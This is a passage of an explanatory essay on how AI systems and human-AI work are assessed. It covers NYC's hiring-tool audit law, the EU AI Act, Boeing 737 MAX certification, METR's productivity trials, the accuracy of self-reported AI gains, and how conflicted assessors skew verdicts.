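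A court can overturn that judgement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave lenders automated scores and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But the question reached the court only because someone who had been refused a loan pursued it.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of what happens when the regulated party decides. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a financial stake in either. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

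The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a program's score 40% of the weight and interviews and references 30% each. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and may reject the same people.

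In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research group Data & Society had argued that an earlier draft defined the tools too narrowly and could weaken the law. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition. The law firm Fisher Phillips has since told employers that the law does not apply to them as long as human managers play the "predominant role". That could lead an employer to give its managers more say, or only to describe their role differently.

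How managers and the software work together determines whether Local Law 144 applies, but the audit it requires measures only the software. For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Suppose a recruiter then reads the 90 selected applications and interviews 20 of the men and 12 of the women. The ratio for the whole process is 0.12 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6, but the published audit can still report 0.8.

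### How many employers complied

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have sent notices to candidates privately. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One used the tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. An outsider can't test these answers without knowing how much weight each employer gives to its software. Researchers can count the employers that publish an audit but can't tell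 whether the others should have, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". The employers were also mainly ones that recruit Cornell graduates, so they don't represent every kind of work.

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, but it is hard to believe that the remaining 98% of these companies used no covered tool in New York.

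The published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio gives lawyers evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost an employer far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day for each violation. Gerchick and colleagues also found that accounting for applicants whose sex or ethnicity was missing from the data could put many tools below 0.8.

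The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City staff found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. City staff had neither followed their own workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

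The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since changed its approach. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect a more aggressive department, with more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department's priorities include automated decisions, and Levine can issue subpoenas, which could finally reveal how employers weigh their software's scores. Official criticism and a new mayor brought about the change, which supports the argument that regulators answer to the public but also means that another mayor could reverse it.

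### Preparing a decision or making one

Developers face a similar question under the EU's AI Act. The Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and public benefits, but Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To be exempt, the system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The developer decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but it has to record its reasoning before it puts the system on the market and show the record to any authority that asks.

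New York's test depends on how an employer uses the software, while the EU's depends on what the developer intends. Actual use can quickly depart from that intention. An assistant that summarises a claimant's file is preparing the decision if the caseworker then reads the file. But in a busy week the caseworker may read only the summary, and the developer's record of its intentions would not change.

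The EU's exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's performance at work or financial situation. A program that ranks job applicants would normally do this, and so would count as high-risk even if its developer says a recruiter makes the final decision. Authorities can also reclassify a system and fine a developer that mislabelled it to escape the rules. But they have to find the system first, and a company that thinks it is exempt has little reason to draw attention to itself.

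### Who gathers the evidence and who judges it

Governments can hand much of an assessment to the company concerned or do nearly all of it themselves.

| Arrangement | Who gathers the data | Who judges it | What the state can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer or software vendor | An auditor calculates the ratios, and the city can review them | Fine a missing audit, but not a low ratio |
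| EU conformity check | The developer | Usually the developer | Order corrections, withdraw the system or impose fines |
| Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing employees acting for the aviation regulator, and the regulator itself | Refuse a certificate or ground the aircraft |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | Warn the developer, ministers and the public |
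| Utah's prescribing pilot | The company and the reviewing physician | The physician judges prescriptions, and the state judges the pilot | End or change the pilot |

For most high-risk uses, a developer will assess its own system before selling it in the EU. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the AI Act, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and attaches the CE mark. No outside body has to approve the result, though some biometric systems and many medical devices need an independent certifier.

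The developer must design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. That person must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too readily, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are sensible, but they don't establish that human review works. A benefits assistant could have a clear warning and an override button, and a trained caseworker could still approve every draft in ten seconds. The Act does not expressly require anyone to measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the caseworker catches.

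Developers must keep collecting data on how their systems perform after sale, so evidence that staff are rubber-stamping the systems' outputs may emerge later. Deployers would supply that evidence, though it would embarrass their own staff, and the developer would receive it first.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator accepts a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will work with automation. MCAS, the software at the centre of the aircraft's crashes, was a conventional program, not AI. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise a familiar kind of fault and correct it with an existing procedure.

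The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in a September 2019 report. In Boeing's simulator tests, the aircraft's tail surface moved as a faulty MCAS would move it, but Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this, so the test pilots didn't face the other alarms that failure would set off. Crews in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 faced those alarms and didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

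The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In its final report in September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee described a Boeing simulator session with a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to a wrongly activated MCAS and who judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, but Boeing did not tell the FAA about it. That December, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

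Stein and colleagues list aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved in all three stages of an audit. Yet their involvement did not lead to a realistic test of pilots with the faulty system. The claim that a doctor or caseworker "will review" an AI's output is a similar assumption. A regulator could require the company to test it with ordinary staff, under ordinary pressure, on cases where the AI is wrong.

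**Public testing institutes.** Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, designs its own tests, runs them and judges the results. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* states that the safeguards were off and there were no active defenders. The institute's ability to build such a test shows that a government can have the necessary expertise, at least in cybersecurity.

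That test measured AI alone, but the institute has also compared people with and without AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a study in which AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with using only the internet. Using the same design with caseworkers and benefit claims would answer the question about the benefits office. Public institutes have so far concentrated on severe dangers, where Stein and colleagues think governments are most needed. The British institute depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release, so it has some of the same reasons as a private evaluator to stay on good terms with them.

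On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

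For the first 100 patients, the physician can therefore stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, but from the 101st, the physician can only discover it later. This schedule is a cautious way to collect evidence that no laboratory test could provide, because a poor result early on affects few people. But the evidence is limited by the small number of patients. If a physician finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. That may be good enough for a mild skin cream, but not for a drug that can cause serious harm in one patient in a thousand.

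The schedule also depends on real review. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve anything reasonable, so approval would be weak evidence that the choice was best. The state could ask the physician to choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, and have a second physician, whom the company doesn't pay, examine the disagreements. It could also follow up a group of patients who saw a doctor in the usual way. Without that group, the pilot can show that the AI makes few obvious mistakes, but not how its patients fare compared with patients who see a doctor.

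### Proposals for compulsory assessment

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

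Most of this concerns models, but the waiting period would apply to how people and AI work together. A developer's researchers would have to wait before handing work to their newest model, which would give evaluators time to examine the arrangement first. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI are there by agreement, and the company can narrow their access. A law could impose consequences for refusing access.

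Other proposals that autumn were weaker. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries in November to agree within a year on a global framework backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed that month, promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

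David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is that established companies want rules that newcomers can't afford. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already criticised the September essay on other grounds. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was by then ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public.

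Amodei's company, Anthropic, has an interest in the outcome. A leading company can gain if everyone has to slow down, and one worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford an audit. But a waiting period would first bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a government that can block training can block Anthropic's. Outside testing might also expose faults that the company would prefer to handle privately. So the headline proposals don't settle whether the charge is fair.

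The effect of such a law would probably depend on its wording. New York's Local Law 144 defined "substantially assist" so narrowly that most employers were free to say the law didn't apply to them. The equivalent phrase in Amodei's plan is "much stronger model". If developers decide for themselves when a new model is much stronger than the last, they will also decide when they have to wait.

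## How accurately people judge their own work with AI

Developers, employers, auditors and regulators can all use self-reports, which are people's own estimates of how AI affects their work. For example, Anthropic polled its staff, and British departments asked Copilot users how many minutes they saved each day. Even honest users can find such questions hard, because they may know that a report took two hours with AI but have to guess how long it would have taken without it.

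### METR's trial of experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested these guesses in a randomised trial for METR. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

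Each programmer listed real tasks their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They usually recorded their screens. They submitted the finished code for the project's normal review and reported how long they had spent.

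The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They forecast beforehand that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had done so by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with 34 economists forecasting 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists forecasting 38%.

The data are reasonably consistent with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39% (the confidence interval), so AI may have barely slowed the programmers down or slowed them by more than a third. Even the low end is far from the 20% saving they reported, so the study shows more clearly that they misjudged AI's effect than how large the effect was. Simply comparing average times gives a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues' estimate is lower because they adjusted for task difficulty, and the programmers' forecasts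 suggested that the tasks with AI were slightly harder.

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. The trial relied on their own records of how long each task took, yet they didn't notice that the tasks with AI were taking longer.

The slowdown occurred with tools from early 2025, among programmers who already knew their projects very well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable tools could speed up the same programmers, and thought AI might already help on new or unfamiliar projects. Employers therefore can't use the trial to judge whether today's models save time. Even if programmers do save time now, they may still misjudge how much.

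### The trial that programmers didn't want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to measure the effect of newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the result. The trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out AI having no effect.

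METR's main concern is the people and tasks missing from the data. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

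Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 25%, but if the programmer withholds those three tasks from a trial, even a perfectly run one will measure only 10%.

Some programmers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

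A randomised trial can therefore mislead too, and METR thinks this one probably understated the gain. The problem is likely to get worse as AI improves, because people will be even less willing to work without it. METR believes that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It bases this belief mainly on conversations with participants, although it had just shown how unreliable programmers' impressions can be.

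These missing people and tasks don't explain the error in the first trial, because the estimates and the measurements came from the same 16 people. But 16 people is a small group, and in May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had compared self-reports with a field experiment on the same people using the same measure.

One way to avoid the recruitment problem is to let everyone use AI. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could withhold one. But the pilot only compares two models on a single task, so it can't show how much either one helps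 compared with working alone.

### Expecting AI to save time on simple tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared expectations with results for a much larger group in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data. Of its 1,237 participants, 401 predicted how long short tasks would take with and without AI help. The other 836 did the tasks, either unaided or with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. The tasks included naming ten Olympic medallists and explaining how to boil an egg.

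People expected AI to save about 68 seconds per task, but overall it made no significant difference to how long they took. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they predicted. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. The largest error was on a logic problem, where people expected AI to save more than two minutes but took almost two minutes longer with it. GPT-4o's answers to that problem were long and hard to follow.

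The same team ran three more preregistered studies, with 2,691 participants, for *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In one of them, separate groups again predicted and completed a set of simple tasks:

| | Average predicted time | Average actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

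The actual time saving was too small to distinguish from zero. On the easiest tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, people took ten seconds longer with AI. They spent an average of about 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds dealing with the answers. In the earlier study, the model had taken only about three seconds to respond, so people may have pictured that short wait and forgotten the work of writing the prompt and dealing with the answer.

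People also underestimated how often they would use AI. One group said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, but another group that was free to choose used it for 47%.

Practice didn't correct these errors. In the last study, people who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, though they still mostly agreed. Yu and colleagues tested people immediately after the first two tasks, so the effect may not last.

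These experiments differ from a workplace survey because the tasks took less than five minutes, the model was old, and most of the comparisons were between forecasts and results. People who forecast badly might still judge a task well once they have finished it. METR's first trial is more informative here because the programmers estimated the time saved both before and after the work, and months of experience barely changed their estimates.

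### How less effort can feel like less time

In the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants rated how demanding, rushed and stressful each task had felt on a seven-point scale after completing it. Their average rating was 0.61 points lower with AI, although the work took just as long. Someone who spends 90 seconds reading an answer instead of writing one may remember the task as easier and conclude that it was quicker. Yu and colleagues suggest that this may cause the error, and their second paper cites research showing that mental load and enjoyment affect how long an activity seems to last.

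Programmers could make the same mistake. In screen recordings from METR's first trial, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said that using AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that they had chosen to work more slowly because it was easier.

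This explanation also doesn't fit all the results on simple tasks. If people mistook effort for time, they should misjudge both in the same way. But in the second paper, they overestimated the effort of working alone and predicted the time correctly. With AI, they predicted the effort correctly but underestimated the time. Forgetting to allow for the time prompts and answers take would better explain that underestimate.

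Reducing effort is still a benefit. A doctor at the end of a long shift might reasonably prefer editing an AI's draft to writing the message from scratch, even if both take the same time. But if doctors mistake lower effort for saved time and report that AI saves them an hour a day, their hospital might book extra patients they don't have time to see.

### Speed gains and value gains

Even an accurate estimate of the time saved can overstate how much more useful someone's work has become, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with a programmer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, producing four of each at one hour per item. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't help with documents. The programmer still spends four hours on each type of work and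 now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so the programmer is 1.33 times as fast at the old tasks. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the programmer is 1.5 times as fast at the new tasks. The gain in value is usually somewhere in between, because four extra pull requests are useful but the programmer wouldn't have spent four more hours on them before. If the value of a day's work is

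value = √(documents × pull requests)

then it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 1.41 times as much. The three figures spread out as AI gets faster. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| Measure of the gain | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| Value of the day's work | 1.41 times | 2.24 times |
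| Speed on the new tasks | 1.5 times | 3 times |

Workers who are asked how much faster AI makes them will probably think of what they did today, which gives the highest figure. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick. For example, an analyst might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. If colleagues would have been happy with a spreadsheet, the dashboard counts as saving about a week but adds less than a week's worth of value. Epoch AI similarly treats time savings as an upper limit in its research on coding, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

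METR thinks the same problem inflated Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on the US economy, because Anthropic applied the time saved on particular requests to whole categories of work. A translator may finish some paragraphs five times as fast with Claude, but may only give Claude the paragraphs it handles well, and the gain on the rest of the work could be much smaller.

Value falls between the two speed figures only if people choose their tasks sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each one. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt that they know this. A programmer who wrongly believes that AI saves time on some kinds of task may do more of them and produce less value overall.

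People may also not see the extra work their use of AI creates for colleagues. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of programming work at 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. AI made coding more productive, but software output didn't rise to match. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A programmer could correctly report finishing a change in half the time without knowing that a colleague spent an extra hour checking it.

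### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about speed and value separately, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value gain were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

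METR worded the value question in three ways. It asked how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months to match one month's work should say they would have produced half the value, but answers to the first and third questions differed noticeably. Companies that each used a different wording could therefore report quite different gains.

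Of the groups METR examined, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of the value they got from AI. Their estimates may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, and METR leans weakly toward this explanation. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. The survey didn't measure how much the staff gained, so it can't show whether their estimates were accurate.

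METR examined seven people who had reported a value gain of at least ten times on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two and was confident both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what AI could do didn't match its own experience. One respondent seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected the gain was in speed or quantity. It had too little information about the remaining two.

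The survey doesn't represent technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while METR's staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. Respondents' answers were fairly consistent, and METR removed only ten people for contradictory or implausible answers, but people can misjudge a gain and still answer consistently about it.

Answers can also shift quickly from one survey to the next. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that Atlassian, which sells software to programming teams, found that the share of programmers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI tools improved over that period, so it would be surprising if the real savings had fallen so far. Different people may have answered, or programmers may have become more realistic, or so used to AI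 that they no longer remembered how long the work took without it. By contrast, METR's respondents, looking back, put their value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026.

### Judging the quality of the work

An employer also needs to know whether people can tell how good their AI-assisted work is. Researchers describe this as calibration, or how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the example of a person who is 70% confident in a set of judgements. If the person is well calibrated, about 70% of the judgements will be right. If fewer are right, the person is overconfident.

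In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt about each problem before answering. They got about 13 right, three more than a comparison group from earlier research that hadn't used AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four. An assessor who compared their estimates with the comparison group's actual scores would conclude that AI had added about seven correct answers, more than twice the real gain.

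In one study, people who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance. An employer that asks its most knowledgeable AI users how well a tool works may therefore get a less accurate answer than it expects. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves and strong performers underestimate themselves, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern disappeared when people used AI, though on average they still overestimated their scores.

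Fernandes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 452 people, this time recruiting their own comparison group without AI and paying participants for accurate self-assessment. The results were similar, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain how people judged themselves in the first experiment. Both experiments used logic problems with one right answer, so the findings may not apply to other kinds of work. A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted contract, for example, has more expertise but may not find out about a mistake for years.

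People may misjudge their work with AI partly because they accept the first answer. According to Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. In the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, more than 70% of the interactions also ended after one exchange. A user who asks a follow-up question or works through the problem separately may discover that the answer is wrong.

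*Beyond the Steeper Curve* points out that two people can submit identical work but understand it very differently. The one who understands it less is less able to spot errors or continue without AI. Learners often don't notice such gaps in their own understanding. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse in an exam without it, and didn't recognise the decline.

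*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links heavy or unreflective AI use to small-to-moderate declines in how accurately people judge their own thinking. It suggests that people who used to create work now mostly combine and check what AI produces, and may accept anything plausible. The review searched for negative effects, so it can't show how often AI has no such effect or improves people's judgement.

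### What self-reports are good for

A company can cheaply collect self-reports from people in many different jobs. Self-reports are also the best source for some questions. Only the user knows whether a task felt less tiring, and a manager would struggle to work out from a log which tasks someone would have skipped without AI. Self-reports can also help a company decide where to measure. If most staff say that AI helps with spreadsheets but not presentations, their employer can start a trial with spreadsheets. METR's first trial supports this use, because its programmers knew roughly which tasks would take longest even though they were wrong about AI's effect.

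People's own estimates of their gains from AI are sometimes lower than estimates made by other methods. When METR studied its own staff's transcripts, several staff members also estimated how much AI had sped them up on particular days, and every answer was below the model-based figure. Replacing self-reports with a model's estimates can therefore raise the estimated gain without necessarily making it more accurate.

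Several changes could make self-reports more useful. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed and defining value carefully. Its comparison of three wordings also suggests asking more than one question and publishing all the answers. METR would shorten the survey, because many respondents were tired by the end, and repeat it with the same people to check whether the gains they predicted for the next year match those they report when it ends.

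METR also suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers can see some of the costs programmers miss. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than programmers did. The employer should again leave out managers who chose the tool.

Respondents to METR's survey said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit from their staff's work. In a future version, METR might ask people how much money they would accept to lose access to AI, then take it away from some of them for a month. The possibility of losing access would make people think harder about their answers. This would test how much they value AI for comfort as well as output.

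Paying people to judge themselves accurately doesn't seem to be enough, since it didn't remove the overconfidence that Fernandes and colleagues found. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that learners handed less of their thinking to AI after getting feedback on how they used it. Similar feedback could also help people judge AI's effect correctly, which is different from relying on it less. An employer could ask staff to estimate how long each task will take with and without AI, randomly choose some tasks for them to do without it, and show them how their estimates compared with the results. Because of the problems in METR's second trial, the employer would have to choose from all of their tasks, including the ones they would hate to do without AI.

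## Whether control over an assessment changes its findings

The programmers in METR's first trial had nothing to gain by misjudging their own speed. But an assessor with a stake in the result can mislead readers without making a false statement, through the choices they make before and after measuring.

Suppose the developer of the benefits office's assistant runs its own study to show that caseworkers work faster with it. It controls seven things:

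| What the developer controls | A choice that favours the assistant |
|---|---|
| Question | How quickly a caseworker decides, instead of how long an applicant waits for a correct decision |
| Comparison | Caseworkers who start from a blank page, instead of from the office's usual templates |
| Sample | Keen volunteers and simple applications |
| Measure | Decisions issued, instead of decisions that survive an appeal |
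| Timing | The first month, before any appeals come in |
| Publication | Results from the offices where the assistant did well |
| Assessor | A firm whose methods have suited similar products |

Most of these choices can have innocent explanations. Volunteers are easier to recruit, and a company may not want to wait a year for appeals. A reader therefore can't tell from the choice alone whether the developer was trying to make its product look good.

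### How picking the best result creates a gain

Selective publication can produce an impressive result from nothing. Suppose the assistant makes no difference at all, and the developer measures its effect on productivity in five independent ways. Each measure has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so chance alone will often push a result that far from zero. If the developer had chosen one measure in advance, it would report a gain of zero on average. If it publishes only the best of the five, the expected headline is

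1.163 × 10 ≈ +11.6 points

where 1.163 is the average value of the highest of five random draws from a standard normal distribution. The best result will be above zero 31 times out of 32. With 20 measures to choose from, the expected headline rises to about +18.7 points.

In practice the measures would be correlated, because they would come from the same staff doing the same work. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the expected headline figure would fall to about +8.2 points. Larger studies also reduce the false gain, which is proportional to the standard error. Readers who ignore results that aren't statistically significant are partly protected, but the chance that at least one of the five independent measures shows a significant gain is about 12%, compared with 2.5% for a single measure.

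If the developer published all five, readers could average them. Without any change in the data collected, the average would have a standard error of about 4.5 points and no tendency to favour the assistant.

### What a favourable verdict is worth

Readers can allow for an assessor's interests if they have some idea how those interests affect its verdicts. Bayes' rule gives the method:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (chance of this verdict if the system is good ÷ chance of this verdict if it is bad)

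Suppose an honest assessor approves 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones, while an assessor with a conflict of interest approves 95% of good systems and 80% of bad ones. Before seeing an assessment, a reader thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad.

| Verdict | Chance if good | Chance if bad | Chance that the system is good, given the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assessor approves | 90% | 20% | 82% |
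| Honest assessor rejects | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Conflicted assessor approves | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Conflicted assessor rejects | 5% | 20% | 20% |

The conflicted assessor's approval barely changes the reader's mind, because the assessor would probably have approved a bad system too. A rejection from the same assessor lowers the chance that the system is good from 50% to 20%. This is why Anthropic's decision to halve its own estimate of AI's economic effect deserves more weight than the original estimate.

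In this example, the honest assessor's rejection is stronger evidence than the conflicted assessor's, although people sometimes treat an admission against interest as the best evidence. The conflicted assessor still rejects one good system in 20, perhaps through incompetence. If it rejected only one in 100, its rejection would leave a 5% chance that the system was good and would be the strongest verdict in the table.

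*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) gives an extreme example of approval so common that investors could learn almost nothing from it. In 2000, the Nasdaq share index fell by 41%, yet 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations to clients were "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". Many analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies they were rating.

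A company can also weaken an approval without using a conflicted assessor. Suppose it privately asks up to three honest assessors, one after another, and publishes the first approval. If their errors are independent, a bad system has a 49% chance of being approved (1 − 0.8³), and a good system is almost certain to be. A reader who knew this would put the chance that the approved system is good at 67% instead of 82%, but only the company knows how many assessors it asked.

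### Factory audits in Gujarat

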